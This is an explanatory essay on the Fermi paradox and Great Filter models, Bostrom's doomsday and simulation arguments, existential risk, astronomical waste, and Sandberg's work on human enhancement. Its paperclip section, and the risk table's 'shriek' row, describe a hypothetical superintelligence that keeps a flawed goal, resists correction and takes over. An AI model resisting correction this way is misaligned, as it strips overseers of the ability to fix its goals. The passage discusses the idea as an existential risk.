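Suppose that a million civilisations have reached our stage and none has expanded into space. If a tenth of them saw no sign of others and took precautions because of it, such precautions have failed 100,000 times. Shulman concluded that a plan would offer real hope only if humanity was highly unusual in adopting it, or if some strange accident had made it possible. Knowing about the Great Filter is not enough, because too many other civilisations would have known about it.

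Bostrom had made nearly the same point in August 1996, when he asked why we should avoid doom if everybody else had failed. He suggested that humanity might have to try something absurd that no one else would think of, such as chopping off every newborn's right arm. Hanson was not persuaded, answering that it depended on how much of the filter remained and that "hard times are no reason to give up". Both replies seem right. Shulman's argument is strong if nearly the whole filter lies ahead, but weak if most of it is behind us.

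### Probabilities in place of best guesses

The usual way to estimate the number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy, N, is an equation that the astronomer Frank Drake devised:

N = R* × fₚ × nₑ × fₗ × fᵢ × f꜀ × L

The Drake equation multiplies the rate at which stars form, the fraction of them with planets, the number of habitable planets in each such system, the fractions of those planets that develop life, then intelligence, then detectable technology, and the number of years such a civilisation lasts. Most people who use the equation put in a best guess for each term. In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) argued that this method produces the paradox because it treats each guess as certain.

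"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" gives a simple example in which the chance of a civilisation arising around a given star is the product of nine unknown factors, each between 0 and 0.2. If every factor is set to its middle value, 0.1, there is one civilisation for every billion stars. A galaxy of 100 billion stars would then have 100 civilisations on average, and the chance of it having none would be about 4 in 10⁴⁴. But if a computer draws each factor at random from its range, 21.45% of the simulated galaxies are empty, because several factors are sometimes small at once and make the product tiny.

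They then applied the method to the real equation in two ways. In one they recombined other researchers' published estimates for each term. In the other they chose their own ranges. The range for the origin of life was enormous because nobody knows how the first living things formed. Its typical value was one origin per habitable planet, with a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. Finally, they updated the second set of results to account for various kinds of failure to detect aliens.

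| Basis of the estimate | Alone in the galaxy | Alone in the observable universe |
|---|---|---|
| Published estimates, recombined | 30% | 10% |
| Sandberg and colleagues' own ranges | 52% | 38% |
| Own ranges, with no signals from 1,000 nearby stars | 53% | 39% |
| Own ranges, with no galaxy-wide engineering seen elsewhere | 66% | 54% |
| Own ranges, with no settlement of our part of the galaxy | 99.6% | 85% |

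The average in their own model is 27 million civilisations per galaxy, but the median is only 0.32, because a few very optimistic draws pull up the average. An empty sky is therefore not very surprising, and explaining it doesn't require a mysterious mechanism that destroys every civilisation.

The percentages depend on the width of the ranges, and a chemist who thinks life starts readily could reject a spread of 50 orders of magnitude. The figures in the first row are therefore perhaps the most persuasive. They are based on estimates by other researchers, many of them optimists, and still imply nearly a one in three chance that we are alone in the galaxy.

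These results make the 1998 argument much less alarming. When Sandberg and colleagues updated on the absence of settlement, which was Hanson's main evidence, the median chance of life starting on a suitable planet fell by a factor of about 10³⁷, while the median lifetime of a civilisation hardly changed. This is because the update mostly lowers whichever estimate was least certain, which here was the chance of life starting. So they think the silent sky gives no good reason for pessimism about human survival.

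But Bostrom's reason for hoping that Mars is lifeless still holds. Sandberg and colleagues accept that their conclusion could change if the uncertainty about the past steps shrank to less than about seven orders of magnitude, and finding life that arose independently on Mars would remove much of that uncertainty.

### Grabby aliens

Hanson returned to the subject to ask a different question: why has humanity appeared so early? About 95% of stars will outlast the Sun, and some will last roughly two thousand times as long. In the hard-steps model, a planet's chance of producing advanced life rises as the n-th power of the time available, where n is the number of hard steps. With six hard steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long has a million times the chance. Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, calculate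 that more than 99% of advanced life should appear after today, unless there are fewer than three hard steps and no planet stays habitable for more than 50 billion years.

They explain our early date by a deadline. Some civilisations, which they call "grabby", expand quickly, visibly change the space they occupy and prevent new civilisations from arising there. Once they have filled the universe, it will be too late for anyone like us to appear. Humanity is early because only early civilisations can find themselves in an empty region. The model has three parameters:

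| Parameter | Evidence | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| How steeply the chance of a grabby civilisation rises with time | Number of hard steps in Earth's history | A power of about 6, plausibly 3 to 12 |
| How soon such civilisations appear | Today's date, treated as typical of their starting dates | Uncertain by about a factor of two |
| How fast they expand | We see none in the sky | More than half the speed of light |

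The number of hard steps is uncertain. Earth should remain habitable for complex life for about 1.1 billion years, which implies about four hard steps, but life took about 0.4 billion years to appear, which implies about twelve. Hanson's 1998 essay predicted only 0.3 billion more habitable years. His August 1996 draft gave a figure of about one billion, which now looks more accurate.

The estimate of how fast grabby civilisations expand depends on a selection effect. If a civilisation starts a billion light years away and expands at half the speed of light, then, ignoring the expansion of the universe, its light arrives after one billion years and its colonists after two billion. Anyone here has a billion years in which to see it coming. At nine-tenths of the speed of light, this falls to about 110 million years. If grabby civilisations are common but we see none, they probably expand quickly.

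With these estimates, grabby civilisations already control 40 to 50% of the volume of the universe. Each will eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and our descendants could meet one in about 200 million to 2 billion years. At the paper's average of 100 million stars per galaxy, that is one grabby civilisation for every 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁵ stars. The filter is still huge, but much smaller than the 1 in 10²⁰ that Hanson gave the Extropians. In 1998 he took the empty sky to mean that almost no civilisation ever expands, whereas in the new model many do and we can't see them yet.

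Even after this revision, a hopeful future still conflicted with a successful search for aliens. At the middle estimate of six, we should expect another civilisation to have ever existed in our galaxy only if quiet civilisations outnumber grabby ones by more than ten thousand to one. We should expect one to be active there now only if the ratio exceeds ten million to one, even if each lasts a million years. Anyone who hopes to pick up a nearby signal soon should therefore give humanity less than a one in ten million chance of expanding. Respondents to one of the authors' Twitter polls put the chance at about one in 2.5.

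The timing results assume that humanity's date is typical of the dates at which grabby civilisations begin. This is a strong assumption to make about a single observation, especially as we might never become grabby. Hanson and colleagues reply that our date is evidence whether or not we do, just as you can judge a planet's gravity from how high you could jump, even if you never jump.

### Replies from 2024 to 2026

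The model also depends on hard steps. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, think there may have been none. On their account, complex cells and animals appeared late because the early Earth could not support them, and each followed once conditions allowed. A development that seems to have happened only once may have happened several times in lineages that later died out. Hanson had already noted in 1998 that complex cells appear in the fossil record at about the time oxygen built up in the air.

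Mills and colleagues do not claim to have refuted the older model. They grant that the five most popular candidates for hard steps are fairly evenly spaced, about 0.84 billion years apart on average, much as the model predicts. If they are right, intelligence was fairly likely to evolve on Earth-like planets, and by Hanson's reasoning our future looks worse. They also point out that most people who search for alien signals are not puzzled by the silence, because so little of the sky has been searched. This explains the lack of radio signals well, but it does less to explain why nobody has settled here.

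*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) questions whether expansion would be visible. If machines spread through space without leaving obvious traces, the lack of a visible frontier is weaker evidence that nobody is expanding, and searching the Moon for alien artefacts becomes more worthwhile. Sandberg raised a similar possibility in 1996, and it is still open to the same objection, that one conspicuous expander nearby would be enough to undermine it. Hanson and colleagues considered a version in which expanding aliens make real but subtle changes to the space they occupy. Astronomers could then look for long circular arcs in the sky where alien territory ends, but could no longer infer from an empty sky how fast the aliens travel.

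Others have kept Hanson's framework and proposed new filters. *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026) suggests the genetic code and symbolic language, which are close to the two hard steps that Carter suggested in 1983. *The Great Filter hypothesis* (2026) suggests depopulation, a filter that is still ahead of us. Depopulation is a doubtful filter, though it may well cause trouble on Earth. Over thousands of years, any group that kept having children would replace the groups that did not, and the filter would have to prevent this on practically every inhabited planet.

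## Nick Bostrom's first papers on existential risk, 2000 to 2005

Bostrom had been interested in how the world might end since at least 1996, but his early work on extinction drew heavily on a technical problem in probability. He opens his doctoral thesis, *Observational Selection Effects and Probability* (2000), with a fishing net that can't hold anything shorter than 20 centimetres. Catching a hundred long fish with it is no reason to think the lake has no short ones. Our evidence about human survival is filtered in a similar way. Any species that looks back will find that it has survived so far, even if most species like it died out, so a long run of survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

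In his thesis, Bostrom also examined in depth an argument that extinction is probably much closer than most people think. Its main defender was the philosopher John Leslie, whose book Hanson had recommended to the Extropians. Bostrom thanks Leslie for patiently explaining the argument to him.

### The doomsday argument

The physicist Brandon Carter thought of the doomsday argument first but did not publish it, and Leslie set it out clearly in print in 1989. In *Anthropic Bias* (2002), the book that followed the thesis, Bostrom explains it with two urns. One holds ten balls and the other a million, each set numbered from 1. A man picks an urn by tossing a coin, draws a ball at random and gets number 7. The chance of this is one in ten with the small urn and one in a million with the big one, so the probability that he has the small urn rises from 50% to 99.999%.

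Now replace the balls with people, numbered in order of birth. Bostrom puts the number of humans so far at about 60 billion. Suppose that the final total will be either 200 billion ("doom soon") or 200 trillion ("doom late"), and that ordinary evidence about wars, diseases and so on gives doom soon a 5% chance. Under what Bostrom calls the Self-Sampling Assumption, you should reason as if you were a random pick from all the humans who will ever live. The chance of having your particular birth number is then 1 in 200 billion if doom comes soon and 1 in 200 trillion if it comes late. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities on new evidence, gives:

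P(doom soon) = (0.05 / 200 billion) / (0.05 / 200 billion + 0.95 / 200 trillion) ≈ 0.98

A 5% risk has become a 98% risk, without any news about wars or diseases.

The physicist Richard Gott published a version in 1993 that leaves out the starting estimate. If our place in history is not special, there is a 95% chance that we are not among the first or last 2.5% of all humans, which would mean that between 1.5 billion and 2.3 trillion people are still to come. Bostrom rejects this version because it ignores everything else we know. For example, a terrorist on his way to blow up Stonehenge with a truck full of explosives should not use its age to predict how long it will last. Doctors can make the same mistake by ignoring how rare a disease is. The London Review of Books' *Apocalypse Not Just Now* gives the example of a disease that affects one person in 10,000 and a test that wrongly gives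 a positive result for only 1% of healthy people. Someone who tests positive still has less than a 1% chance of being ill.

Leslie did include a starting estimate, and he stressed that the argument only shifts it. The result therefore depends heavily on that estimate. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz objects that there are more than two possible totals, and considers a starting estimate in which every total up to 10¹⁰⁰ is equally likely. On that estimate, the update enormously raises the chance that fewer than 200 trillion humans will ever live, but only from almost zero to about 4%.

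In June 2000, Bostrom announced his thesis to the Extropians in *PhD-thesis on Observational Selection Effects*. Yudkowsky replied half an hour later that the doomsday argument must be wrong, since anyone who used it in the early days of industry would have expected humanity to die out almost at once. Bostrom answered the next day that probabilistic reasoning will always mislead people who live at an atypical time, but that they are not irrational to use it. He seems to be right, because if everyone who ever lives bets that they are not among the first 5% of humans, 95% of them will win.

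Bostrom still thinks the argument fails, though for a different reason. A popular reply is that your existence is evidence that there are many people. If a world with a thousand times as many people is a thousand times as likely to include you, this exactly cancels the doomsday shift, and the risk goes back to 5%. Bostrom rejects this reply because it would also let a philosopher conclude, without any empirical evidence, that the universe is full of observers. He prefers to question the comparison group. In his revised theory, people who know they live early don't have to treat themselves as random picks from a group that includes everyone who lives late, so the number of later people no longer counts against a long future. This avoids the argument more than it refutes it, since there is no agreed rule for choosing the group. Bostrom admitted as much in 2002, and did not rely on the doomsday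 argument in his own estimate of the risk.

### The simulation argument

Bostrom did rely on another argument about observers. In *Are You Living In a Computer Simulation?* (2001), published in a philosophy journal in 2003, he argues that at least one of three things is true: humanity will very probably die out before becoming "posthuman", meaning far more capable than people are now; posthuman civilisations hardly ever run detailed simulations of their ancestors; or we are almost certainly living in such a simulation.

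Let p be the share of civilisations like ours that become posthuman, s the share of those that run ancestor simulations, and n the average number that each of them runs. If each simulation contains about as many people as one real history, the share of all such people who are simulated is:

p × s × n / (p × s × n + 1)

Suppose that only 1% of civilisations become posthuman and only 1% of those run any simulations, but that each of these runs a million. Then p × s × n is 100, and about 99% of people with experiences like ours are simulated. A posthuman civilisation would have enough computing power to make n huge, so most such people are simulated unless p or s is tiny. Bostrom does not say which of the three possibilities is true. In the 2001 version, he argued against the "transhumanist dogma" that our descendants may well run such simulations while we are certainly not in one.

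The simulation argument assumes that a computer program could be conscious, and anyone who denies this can reject the argument. For those who accept it, the three possibilities include early extinction and our living in a simulation that its operators could shut down. Bostrom therefore included a shutdown in his list of ways the world could end, and thought that omitting it would be "intellectually dishonest" unless someone refuted the argument.

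### A definition of existential risk

Bostrom presented this list in April 2001 in Palo Alto, at a gathering of the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology nonprofit. He then posted a longer version for comments in *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*. The finished paper, *Existential Risks* (2002), came out while he was teaching at Yale.

"Existential Risks" begins by sorting risks by scope (how many people they affect) and intensity (how badly they affect each person). A "terminal" risk kills its victims or permanently ruins their chances of living the kind of life they want. People can recover from an "endurable" risk, or at least find ways to cope.

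| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | Theft of a car | Death, or life in prison |
| Local | Recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global | Moderate global warming | Existential risk |

Bostrom defines an existential risk as one that is both global and terminal, meaning that a bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Ten years of Nazi-style rule over the world would be horrible but endurable, since humanity could eventually recover. Before the first atomic test, some physicists worried that the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. This turned out to be physically impossible, but Bostrom counts the test as the first existential risk that humans created, because his definition depends on how people can best judge a risk at the time.

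He then divides existential risks into four classes, with names that he borrowed partly from T. S. Eliot's lines about how the world ends:

| Class | What happens | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Bang | Intelligent life from Earth dies out fairly suddenly | Nuclear war, an engineered virus |
| Crunch | Humans survive but can never become posthuman | A collapse after the easily mined coal and oil have gone, a world government that stops technology |
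| Shriek | A posthuman world arises but contains very little of what was possible and desirable | One uploaded mind, or a superintelligence with flawed goals, takes over |
| Whimper | A posthuman civilisation gradually and irreversibly loses what we value | Evolution favours efficient workers with no interest in play, or perhaps no consciousness |

Bostrom roughly ranked the bangs by probability, "more to provide a basis for further discussion" than as a firm claim. He put deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first, with bacterium-sized robots that copy themselves and eat the biosphere. Nuclear war was second, the shutdown of a simulation we might be living in third, badly programmed superintelligence fourth and an engineered virus fifth. Natural disease, asteroids and runaway global warming came at the bottom. Humans had survived the risk from asteroids throughout their history, but had no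 such record with the new technologies. He added that the selection effect from his thesis makes the asteroid record slightly weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

In the whimper scenario, software minds could copy themselves almost instantly, so evolution among them would be very fast. Those that spent part of their resources on "hobbies" such as play or art would lose ground to those that spent everything on work and copying. A society could protect the hobbyists by taxing the others, but societies without such a tax would outcompete it. Bostrom concluded that this might be preventable only by a "singleton", a single decision-maker at the highest level, such as a democratic world government or a friendly superintelligence.

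The classes other than bangs depend on what makes a future good, and Bostrom's answer reflects his transhumanism. If people lived happily for another million years with today's bodies and technology, he would count that as a crunch, and so an existential disaster. Someone who sees nothing wrong with staying human could accept everything in the paper about bangs and still reject this. Bostrom saw a related difficulty with shrieks. If a good future must include many of the people alive now, then even a smooth transition eighty years away would be an existential disaster, because nearly all of them would be dead by then. He said he would not try to settle this question.

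In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom restated the definition as a threat of premature extinction, or of permanent and drastic destruction of the potential for desirable future development. "Premature" excludes extinction at the end of humanity's full lifespan, and "desirable" makes the value judgement explicit. He also renamed intensity "severity" and gave the classes plainer names: human extinction, permanent stagnation, flawed realisation and subsequent ruination. Later work mostly uses this version.

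### Leslie and Parfit on extinction

Philosophers had written about extinction before Bostrom. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people think the bigger difference is between peace and the war that kills 99%. Parfit thought the difference between 99% and 100% was much greater, because the Earth will stay habitable for perhaps another billion years and civilisation has existed for only a few thousand. Bostrom gives essentially the same reason in his 2002 and 2003 papers, although he doesn't discuss Parfit in either. According to Ough, Bostrom later rented the master bedroom of Parfit's house in Oxford and collected the rent from the other lodgers, while Parfit slept in a "little cubby hole".

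Leslie is the closer predecessor, and the 2002 paper cites his book *The End of the World* several times. Leslie had already examined nuclear war, disease, nanotechnology and physics accidents, combined them with the doomsday argument, and defended the duty to keep humanity going. He put the chance of extinction within five centuries at about 30%.

Bostrom's main addition was the category of existential risk. Leslie and Parfit wrote about human extinction, while Bostrom grouped extinction with permanent stagnation, permanent tyranny and the slow loss of everything worthwhile, on the grounds that all of them destroy the same future. Bloom, Pace and colleagues, in *Existential risk*, credit him with introducing the term. The category made it possible to ask how likely these outcomes were as a group, and which policies would help against many of them at once.

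### Trial and error, and the maxipok rule

People have learned to deal with fires, epidemics and car accidents by suffering them and then improving their defences. Bostrom argues that this can't work for existential risks because nobody would be left to learn from the first one. The institutions and instincts that grew out of ordinary disasters may therefore be of little use. Safety from extinction is also a global public good. Everyone benefits whether or not they pay for it, so each country has a reason to leave the cost to others.

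Bostrom wrote that setting the probability of an existential disaster below 25% "would be misguided", and that the best estimate might be considerably higher. He called this a subjective opinion, and he didn't add up separate figures for the risks on his list. He thought the greatest dangers over the next couple of centuries would come from advanced technology, but he attached no date to the 25%, so it isn't a forecast for the 21st century. He also said the subject would deserve serious attention even if the probability were only about 1%.

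Some of the policies he drew from this are uncontroversial, such as tracking asteroids and stockpiling medicines. The most influential was probably "differential technological development", which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them, for example by developing vaccines before new biological weapons. The most alarming was the use of force. If one country insisted on developing nanotechnology that could destroy the biosphere, and all persuasion failed, Bostrom thought other countries would have a duty to attack it before it finished. This follows if everyone knows the danger is real. In practice a government would have to act on a forecast, and a mistaken forecast could start a nuclear war, which Bostrom also listed as an existential risk.

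He summed up the ethics in a rule he called maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an okay outcome, meaning any outcome without an existential disaster. If one policy gives a 90% chance of avoiding disaster and a fairly dull future, and another gives an 85% chance and a brilliant one, the first is better under maxipok, because people who have avoided disaster can still improve things later. Maxipok differs from the better-known maximin rule, under which one chooses the action with the best worst case. Since extinction is always possible, it is the worst case of every action, and following maximin would mean "partying as if there were no tomorrow". Bostrom offered maxipok only as a rule of thumb, since survival is not the only moral aim.

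### Lives lost per second of delay

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom estimates how many possible lives are lost if humanity delays settling space. He assumes that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has about 10¹³ stars. With advanced technology, a civilisation might get 10⁴² computer operations per second from the resources around each star. If a human brain needs about 10¹⁷ operations per second, the supercluster could run 10³⁸ human minds at once. If each life lasts a century, each century of delay means the loss of 10³⁸ possible lives, which Bostrom gives as about 10²⁹ per second.

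For readers who doubt that software can have a mind, he repeats the calculation with biological people. Ten billion people around each star would make 10²³ alive at a time, which works out to more than 10¹³ lives lost per second. The two figures differ by a factor of about 10¹⁵, but he says that their exact size doesn't matter as long as they are huge.

Bostrom concludes that a utilitarian, who wants to produce as much well-being as possible, should put preventing extinction ahead of developing technology quickly. The argument seems to favor speed, since bringing space settlement forward by one second would do more good in utilitarian terms than almost any charity. But extinction would lose the whole future, and not just the beginning of it, as delay would.

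Suppose that the resources of space will stay usable for T years and that each year of settlement is worth the same amount. A delay of d years then loses a fraction d/T of the total. Cutting the risk of never getting there by an amount p gains a fraction p. The two are equal when:

d = p × T

Galaxies last for billions of years. Over one billion years, cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of 10 million years, and a one-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than one in a billion. Few delays that people could cause would be long enough to matter. Bostrom therefore tells utilitarians that reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four".

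The "waste" in Bostrom's title "Astronomical Waste" is the loss from delaying humanity's expansion. According to the EA Forum's entry *Astronomical waste*, however, later writers, including Shulman, mostly use the phrase for the much larger loss if humanity never expands at all.

### Objections to astronomical stakes

Many people reject the first step, that a life which never begins is a loss. On a "person-affecting" view, an outcome is bad only if it is bad for somebody, and people who never exist can't miss anything. Bostrom notes that on this view, if no one now alive will benefit from space settlement, sudden extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of six billion people. That is terrible, but he considers it comparable to poverty and disease, so preventing it would be one major cause among several.

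He then points out that some people alive today might live to see space settlement, if medicine or superintelligence arrived in time to stop them ageing. He thinks it would be overconfident to put the chance of this below 1%, and those people might gain billions of years of life. This makes extinction risk very important again, but also speed, because about 150,000 people died every day when he was writing, or roughly 0.9% of the world's population each year. If the survivors can expect enormously long lives, a person-affecting utilitarian should accept a one-year delay only if it lowers the risk of extinction by around 0.9 percentage points. A total utilitarian would accept the same delay for a reduction of one in a billion, so nearly all of Bostrom's conclusions about safety and speed depend on which view is right.

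The main problem for the person-affecting view, which Parfit made famous, is that big decisions about energy or technology change who meets whom, and so which children are born. If we use up the world's resources, the poor people of 2300 can't say we made them worse off, because with a different policy they would never have existed. Most people still think we would have done wrong. But one can accept this and still doubt that an empty galaxy is a tragedy, because we may owe something to the people who will exist without having a duty to create as many people as possible.

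Another worry is that numbers this large can justify almost anything. If there are 10³⁸ lives per century for a billion years, the future could contain 10⁴⁵ lives. A 1 in 10³⁰ chance of saving them would be worth 10¹⁵ lives on average, more than 100,000 times the world's population in 2003. A utilitarian would then have to let everyone alive die for that chance. Bostrom later made fun of this kind of reasoning in *Pascal's Mugging* (2009), a dialogue in which an unarmed mugger gets Blaise Pascal to hand over his wallet by promising him a large enough reward.

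One reply is that the risk of extinction isn't tiny. If it is anywhere near 25%, preparing for it is as reasonable for a government as buying insurance. This reply works less well for individuals, whose effect on the outcome may really be tiny. It is also hard to find a sensible rule for ignoring very small chances. The philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas imagine someone with a ticket for a good prize, who can repeatedly exchange it for a ticket with a very slightly lower chance of a vastly better prize. Each exchange looks worthwhile, but after enough of them the person has almost no chance of winning anything. To avoid this, one has to refuse an exchange that looks excellent, or accept that a series of improvements can make things worse.

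David Thorstad's criticism is the most damaging to the calculation because he accepts utilitarian values and the importance of future people. In *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), he points out that surviving this century doesn't get humanity safely through the next. If every century has the same risk and the same value, removing all of this century's risk adds only the value of one century. This holds whether the risk is 1% or 20%, because a higher risk in every century also means a shorter expected future to save.

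The value of a one-point cut this century therefore depends on how dangerous the later centuries are:

| Risk in each later century | Average length of the future | Value of a one-point cut now |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 500 years | 5 years |
| 1% | 10,000 years | 100 years |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 million years | 10,000 years |
| 1 in 10 million | 1 billion years | 10 million years |

Bostrom's figure of 10 million years appears only in the bottom row. It depends on the assumption that we live in a "time of perils", after which the risk falls almost to nothing and stays there. The risk might fall this way because a disaster on one planet would not kill people on a thousand others, and because a friendly superintelligence or a singleton might be able to prevent most disasters. Thorstad doubts that these safeguards would be enough. Distant settlements give little protection against a hostile superintelligence,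 for example, and will probably come too late for this century's dangers.

Defenders can answer that they don't need to be sure the bottom row is correct. Even a 1% chance that it is would make a one-point cut worth 100,000 years on average. This is a fair reply, but it makes the case for putting extinction above everything else depend on a small chance of an enormous future, which is the kind of reasoning the previous objection was about. The more ordinary case is unaffected, since reducing a 25% risk of killing everyone alive would be worth a great deal of effort even if nobody came after them.

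### The paperclip example

Bostrom gave his best-known illustration of an existential risk in a short paper, *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). He had already written about superintelligence in his 1998 essay "How Long Before Superintelligence?" He thought it might emerge suddenly from roughly human-level AI, perhaps within days, and might then be powerful enough to defeat any attempt to stop it.

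Bostrom argues that a superintelligence could have any goal at all, including making as many paperclips as possible, although people tend to assume that its motives would be human or at least sensible. If programmers gave it the paperclip goal by mistake, it would turn first the Earth and then growing parts of space into "paperclip manufacturing facilities", without hating anyone. The example is a more memorable version of one from the year before, in which a machine told to solve a mathematical problem turns the solar system into a giant calculator and kills the person who asked.

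In the 2003 paper, the paperclips stand for any arbitrary goal that a design error might produce. The paper mentions no factory and no careless order from a manager. Retellings often add a factory, as Ough does in describing a system tasked with improving a paperclip factory's output.

The machine would also resist correction. If it wants X and can see that changing its goal would make X less likely, it has a good reason not to change. Bostrom found this partly reassuring, because a superintelligence that was friendly at the start would try to stay friendly. He therefore recommended giving it a clearly stated top goal of friendliness. But a superintelligence with a bad goal would try to keep it for the same reason, so the programmers may get only one attempt. The argument applies most clearly to a machine with an explicit top goal, which Bostrom noted humans may not have.

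Bostrom did not want to slow down the development of superintelligence. He expected someone to build it sooner or later, and he thought it could help with all the other existential risks, above all nanotechnology. If nanotechnology came first, humanity would have to survive both dangers in turn, whereas a superintelligence that came first and went well could deal with nanotechnology for us. So he concluded that the safest course was to develop superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible". The urgency of this advice depends on the belief that dangerous nanotechnology might be close, and anyone who thinks it is still far away would see much more time to be careful.

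## Anders Sandberg and the Oxford work on human enhancement, 1996 to 2014

Sandberg was interested in human enhancement long before his job involved existential risk. In the 1990s he ran Transhuman Resources, a website about life extension, mind uploading and similar subjects, and from 1996 to 2000 he chaired the Swedish Transhumanist Association.

His most ambitious early paper, "The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects" (1999), is about "Jupiter brains", the transhumanist name for computers the size of a planet. Sandberg asked what the laws of physics would allow such a machine to do. The speed of light limits communication within it. A signal takes about half a second to cross a body as wide as Jupiter, so distant parts of the machine would have to work fairly independently. Heat is another limit, because erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of energy, where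 k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so a machine that erased 10⁴² bits per second would give off more than ten thousand times as much power as the Earth receives from the Sun. FHI later often used the same method, working out from known physics what a technology could achieve if someone built it.

### A right to change one's own body

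In June 2001 Sandberg gave a talk in Berlin on why people should be free to alter their bodies. The official version is *Morphological Freedom* (Sandberg 2013). He starts from a right to life and a right to seek happiness. People have different ideas of happiness, so they need the freedom to act on them. That freedom means little if others control their bodies, so they also have a right to their own bodies. And if someone's happiness depends on a bodily change, from dyeing their hair to changing sex, the same freedom must include a right to make that change, which Sandberg calls morphological freedom.

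Sandberg treats morphological freedom as a negative right, meaning that others may not interfere but don't have to help. "If I want to have green skin, it is my own problem," he writes. The right also covers staying as one is, and his best argument rests on this. He imagines a health official who wants to save money by curing disabled people. Many would welcome a cure, but others have built their lives and self-image around a disability and would find a forced cure an attack on their dignity. A ban on compulsory treatment would not protect them enough, because the official could still call them irresponsible and a waste of public money. Sandberg therefore wants a general right to have an unusual body for any reason. He also thinks individuals should make these decisions because their mistakes harm fewer people than a government's, which affect a whole society.

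Sandberg says that no social circumstances could justify overriding the right to morphological freedom, and critics have mostly attacked this absolutism. The New Atlantis, a conservative American journal, described the idea as liberalism pushed to its logical extreme. Sloat, in *Why Morphological Freedom Is a Fantasy*, objects that complete freedom to modify oneself could endanger future generations, which is a real problem for changes that children inherit. Sandberg limited his main argument to informed, consenting adults and treated "pre-persons" as a special case, so his argument offers little help with whether parents should choose among embryos, the question that later occupied his Oxford colleagues.

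### FHI and the ENHANCE project

Sandberg interviewed at Oxford in July 2005, six months before he started at FHI. According to Ough, he explained some neuroscience to the philosophy faculty's panel and showed that he also knew about web design.

FHI's first big project was ENHANCE, which the European Union funded from 2006 to 2008 to study the ethics and social effects of human enhancement. FHI and the Uehiro Centre took on cognitive enhancement, which means improving abilities such as memory, attention and reasoning. The subject suited the people involved. Sandberg knew about the brain, Bostrom had written in defence of enhancement, and Julian Savulescu, who headed the Uehiro Centre, had argued in 2001 that parents have a duty to select the best children they can.

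Money was another reason. FHI's founding grant paid for only a few people for three years, and Sandberg recalls that academic funders preferred subjects that had a track record and clearly belonged to a discipline. Enhancement could pass as medical ethics, but human extinction did not yet belong to any discipline. The researchers delivered the reports the European Union had paid for and tried to keep some time for the questions that interested them more.

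The Oxford researchers Savulescu and Bostrom edited the collection *Human Enhancement*, which became a standard reference. Their colleague Sandberg co-wrote papers on altering memories and on drugs that might strengthen a marriage.

Bostrom and Sandberg's 2009 review, "Cognitive Enhancement", defined its subject broadly enough to include education, coffee and computers as well as drugs, genetic changes and brain implants. People accept the familiar methods and worry about the new ones, but Bostrom and Sandberg doubted that novelty made a moral difference. They also pointed out that drug regulation was built around disease. A company that wanted to sell a memory drug had to show that it treated an illness, so there was little incentive to test whether it was safe and useful for healthy people. Their broad definition is a useful reminder that enhancement isn't new, but it doesn't show that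 new drugs are as safe as familiar methods such as education, and each method still needs its own evidence.

### The reversal test

Suppose a safe and cheap treatment could make everybody somewhat more intelligent. Critics have worried that people would get bored more easily, compete harder or invent worse weapons. No one can calculate whether the long-run effects would be good, so people have to rely partly on intuition. Bostrom and Ord (2006) argue in *The Reversal Test* that status quo bias distorts these intuitions. They define this bias as an irrational preference for an option because it keeps things as they are.

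Some of their evidence comes from electricity customers in California. Researchers asked two groups, one with much more reliable service than the other, to choose among six combinations of reliability and price. In the group with more reliable service, 60% chose the service they already had and about 6% chose the other group's cheaper, less reliable service. In the second group, 58% chose their own unreliable service and about 6% chose the reliable one. Tastes might differ a little between the groups, but hardly enough to explain these results.

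Bostrom and Ord's reversal test is for people who think that raising intelligence would do more harm than good. Bostrom and Ord ask them whether lowering it would be an improvement. Nearly all will say no, so they must believe that the present level is a local optimum, meaning that a small change in either direction would make things worse. But average intelligence could have settled at many levels, and only a few of those could be local optima, so it would be quite a coincidence if ours were one of them. Bostrom and Ord therefore think that these people should explain why the present level is a local optimum, and that if they can't, we should suspect bias.

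Some explanations are good ones. Making everyone four inches taller would bring no obvious benefit, and clothes, cars and buildings would no longer fit, so it is reasonable to oppose a change in either direction. Bostrom and Ord consider four explanations that someone might give in the case of intelligence:

| Explanation | Bostrom and Ord's reply |
|---|---|
| Evolution has already found the best level | It found a level that suited hunter-gatherers who were short of food and had no use for algebra |
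| Changing over would cost too much | Schools and tax codes would need revising once, but the benefits would be permanent |
| The consequences are too uncertain | They could also be much better than expected, and cleverer people might prevent disasters |
| We have no duty to create better people | Most people would still refuse to select an embryo with a severe mental disability |

Opponents may think the cost of the change is higher than Bostrom and Ord suppose. The double reversal test is meant for them. In this story, a poison that causes mild brain damage gets into the water supply and nobody can remove it. Scientists have a gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence by just enough to make up for the damage. Most people would want to use it. Years later, the poison starts to disappear. If the poison costs five IQ points and the therapy adds five, the average changes as follows:

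| Situation | Effect of poison | Effect of therapy | Average IQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean water | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Poisoned water | −5 | 0 | 95 |
| Poisoned water, with therapy | −5 | +5 | 100 |
| Clean water again, with therapy | 0 | +5 | 105 |

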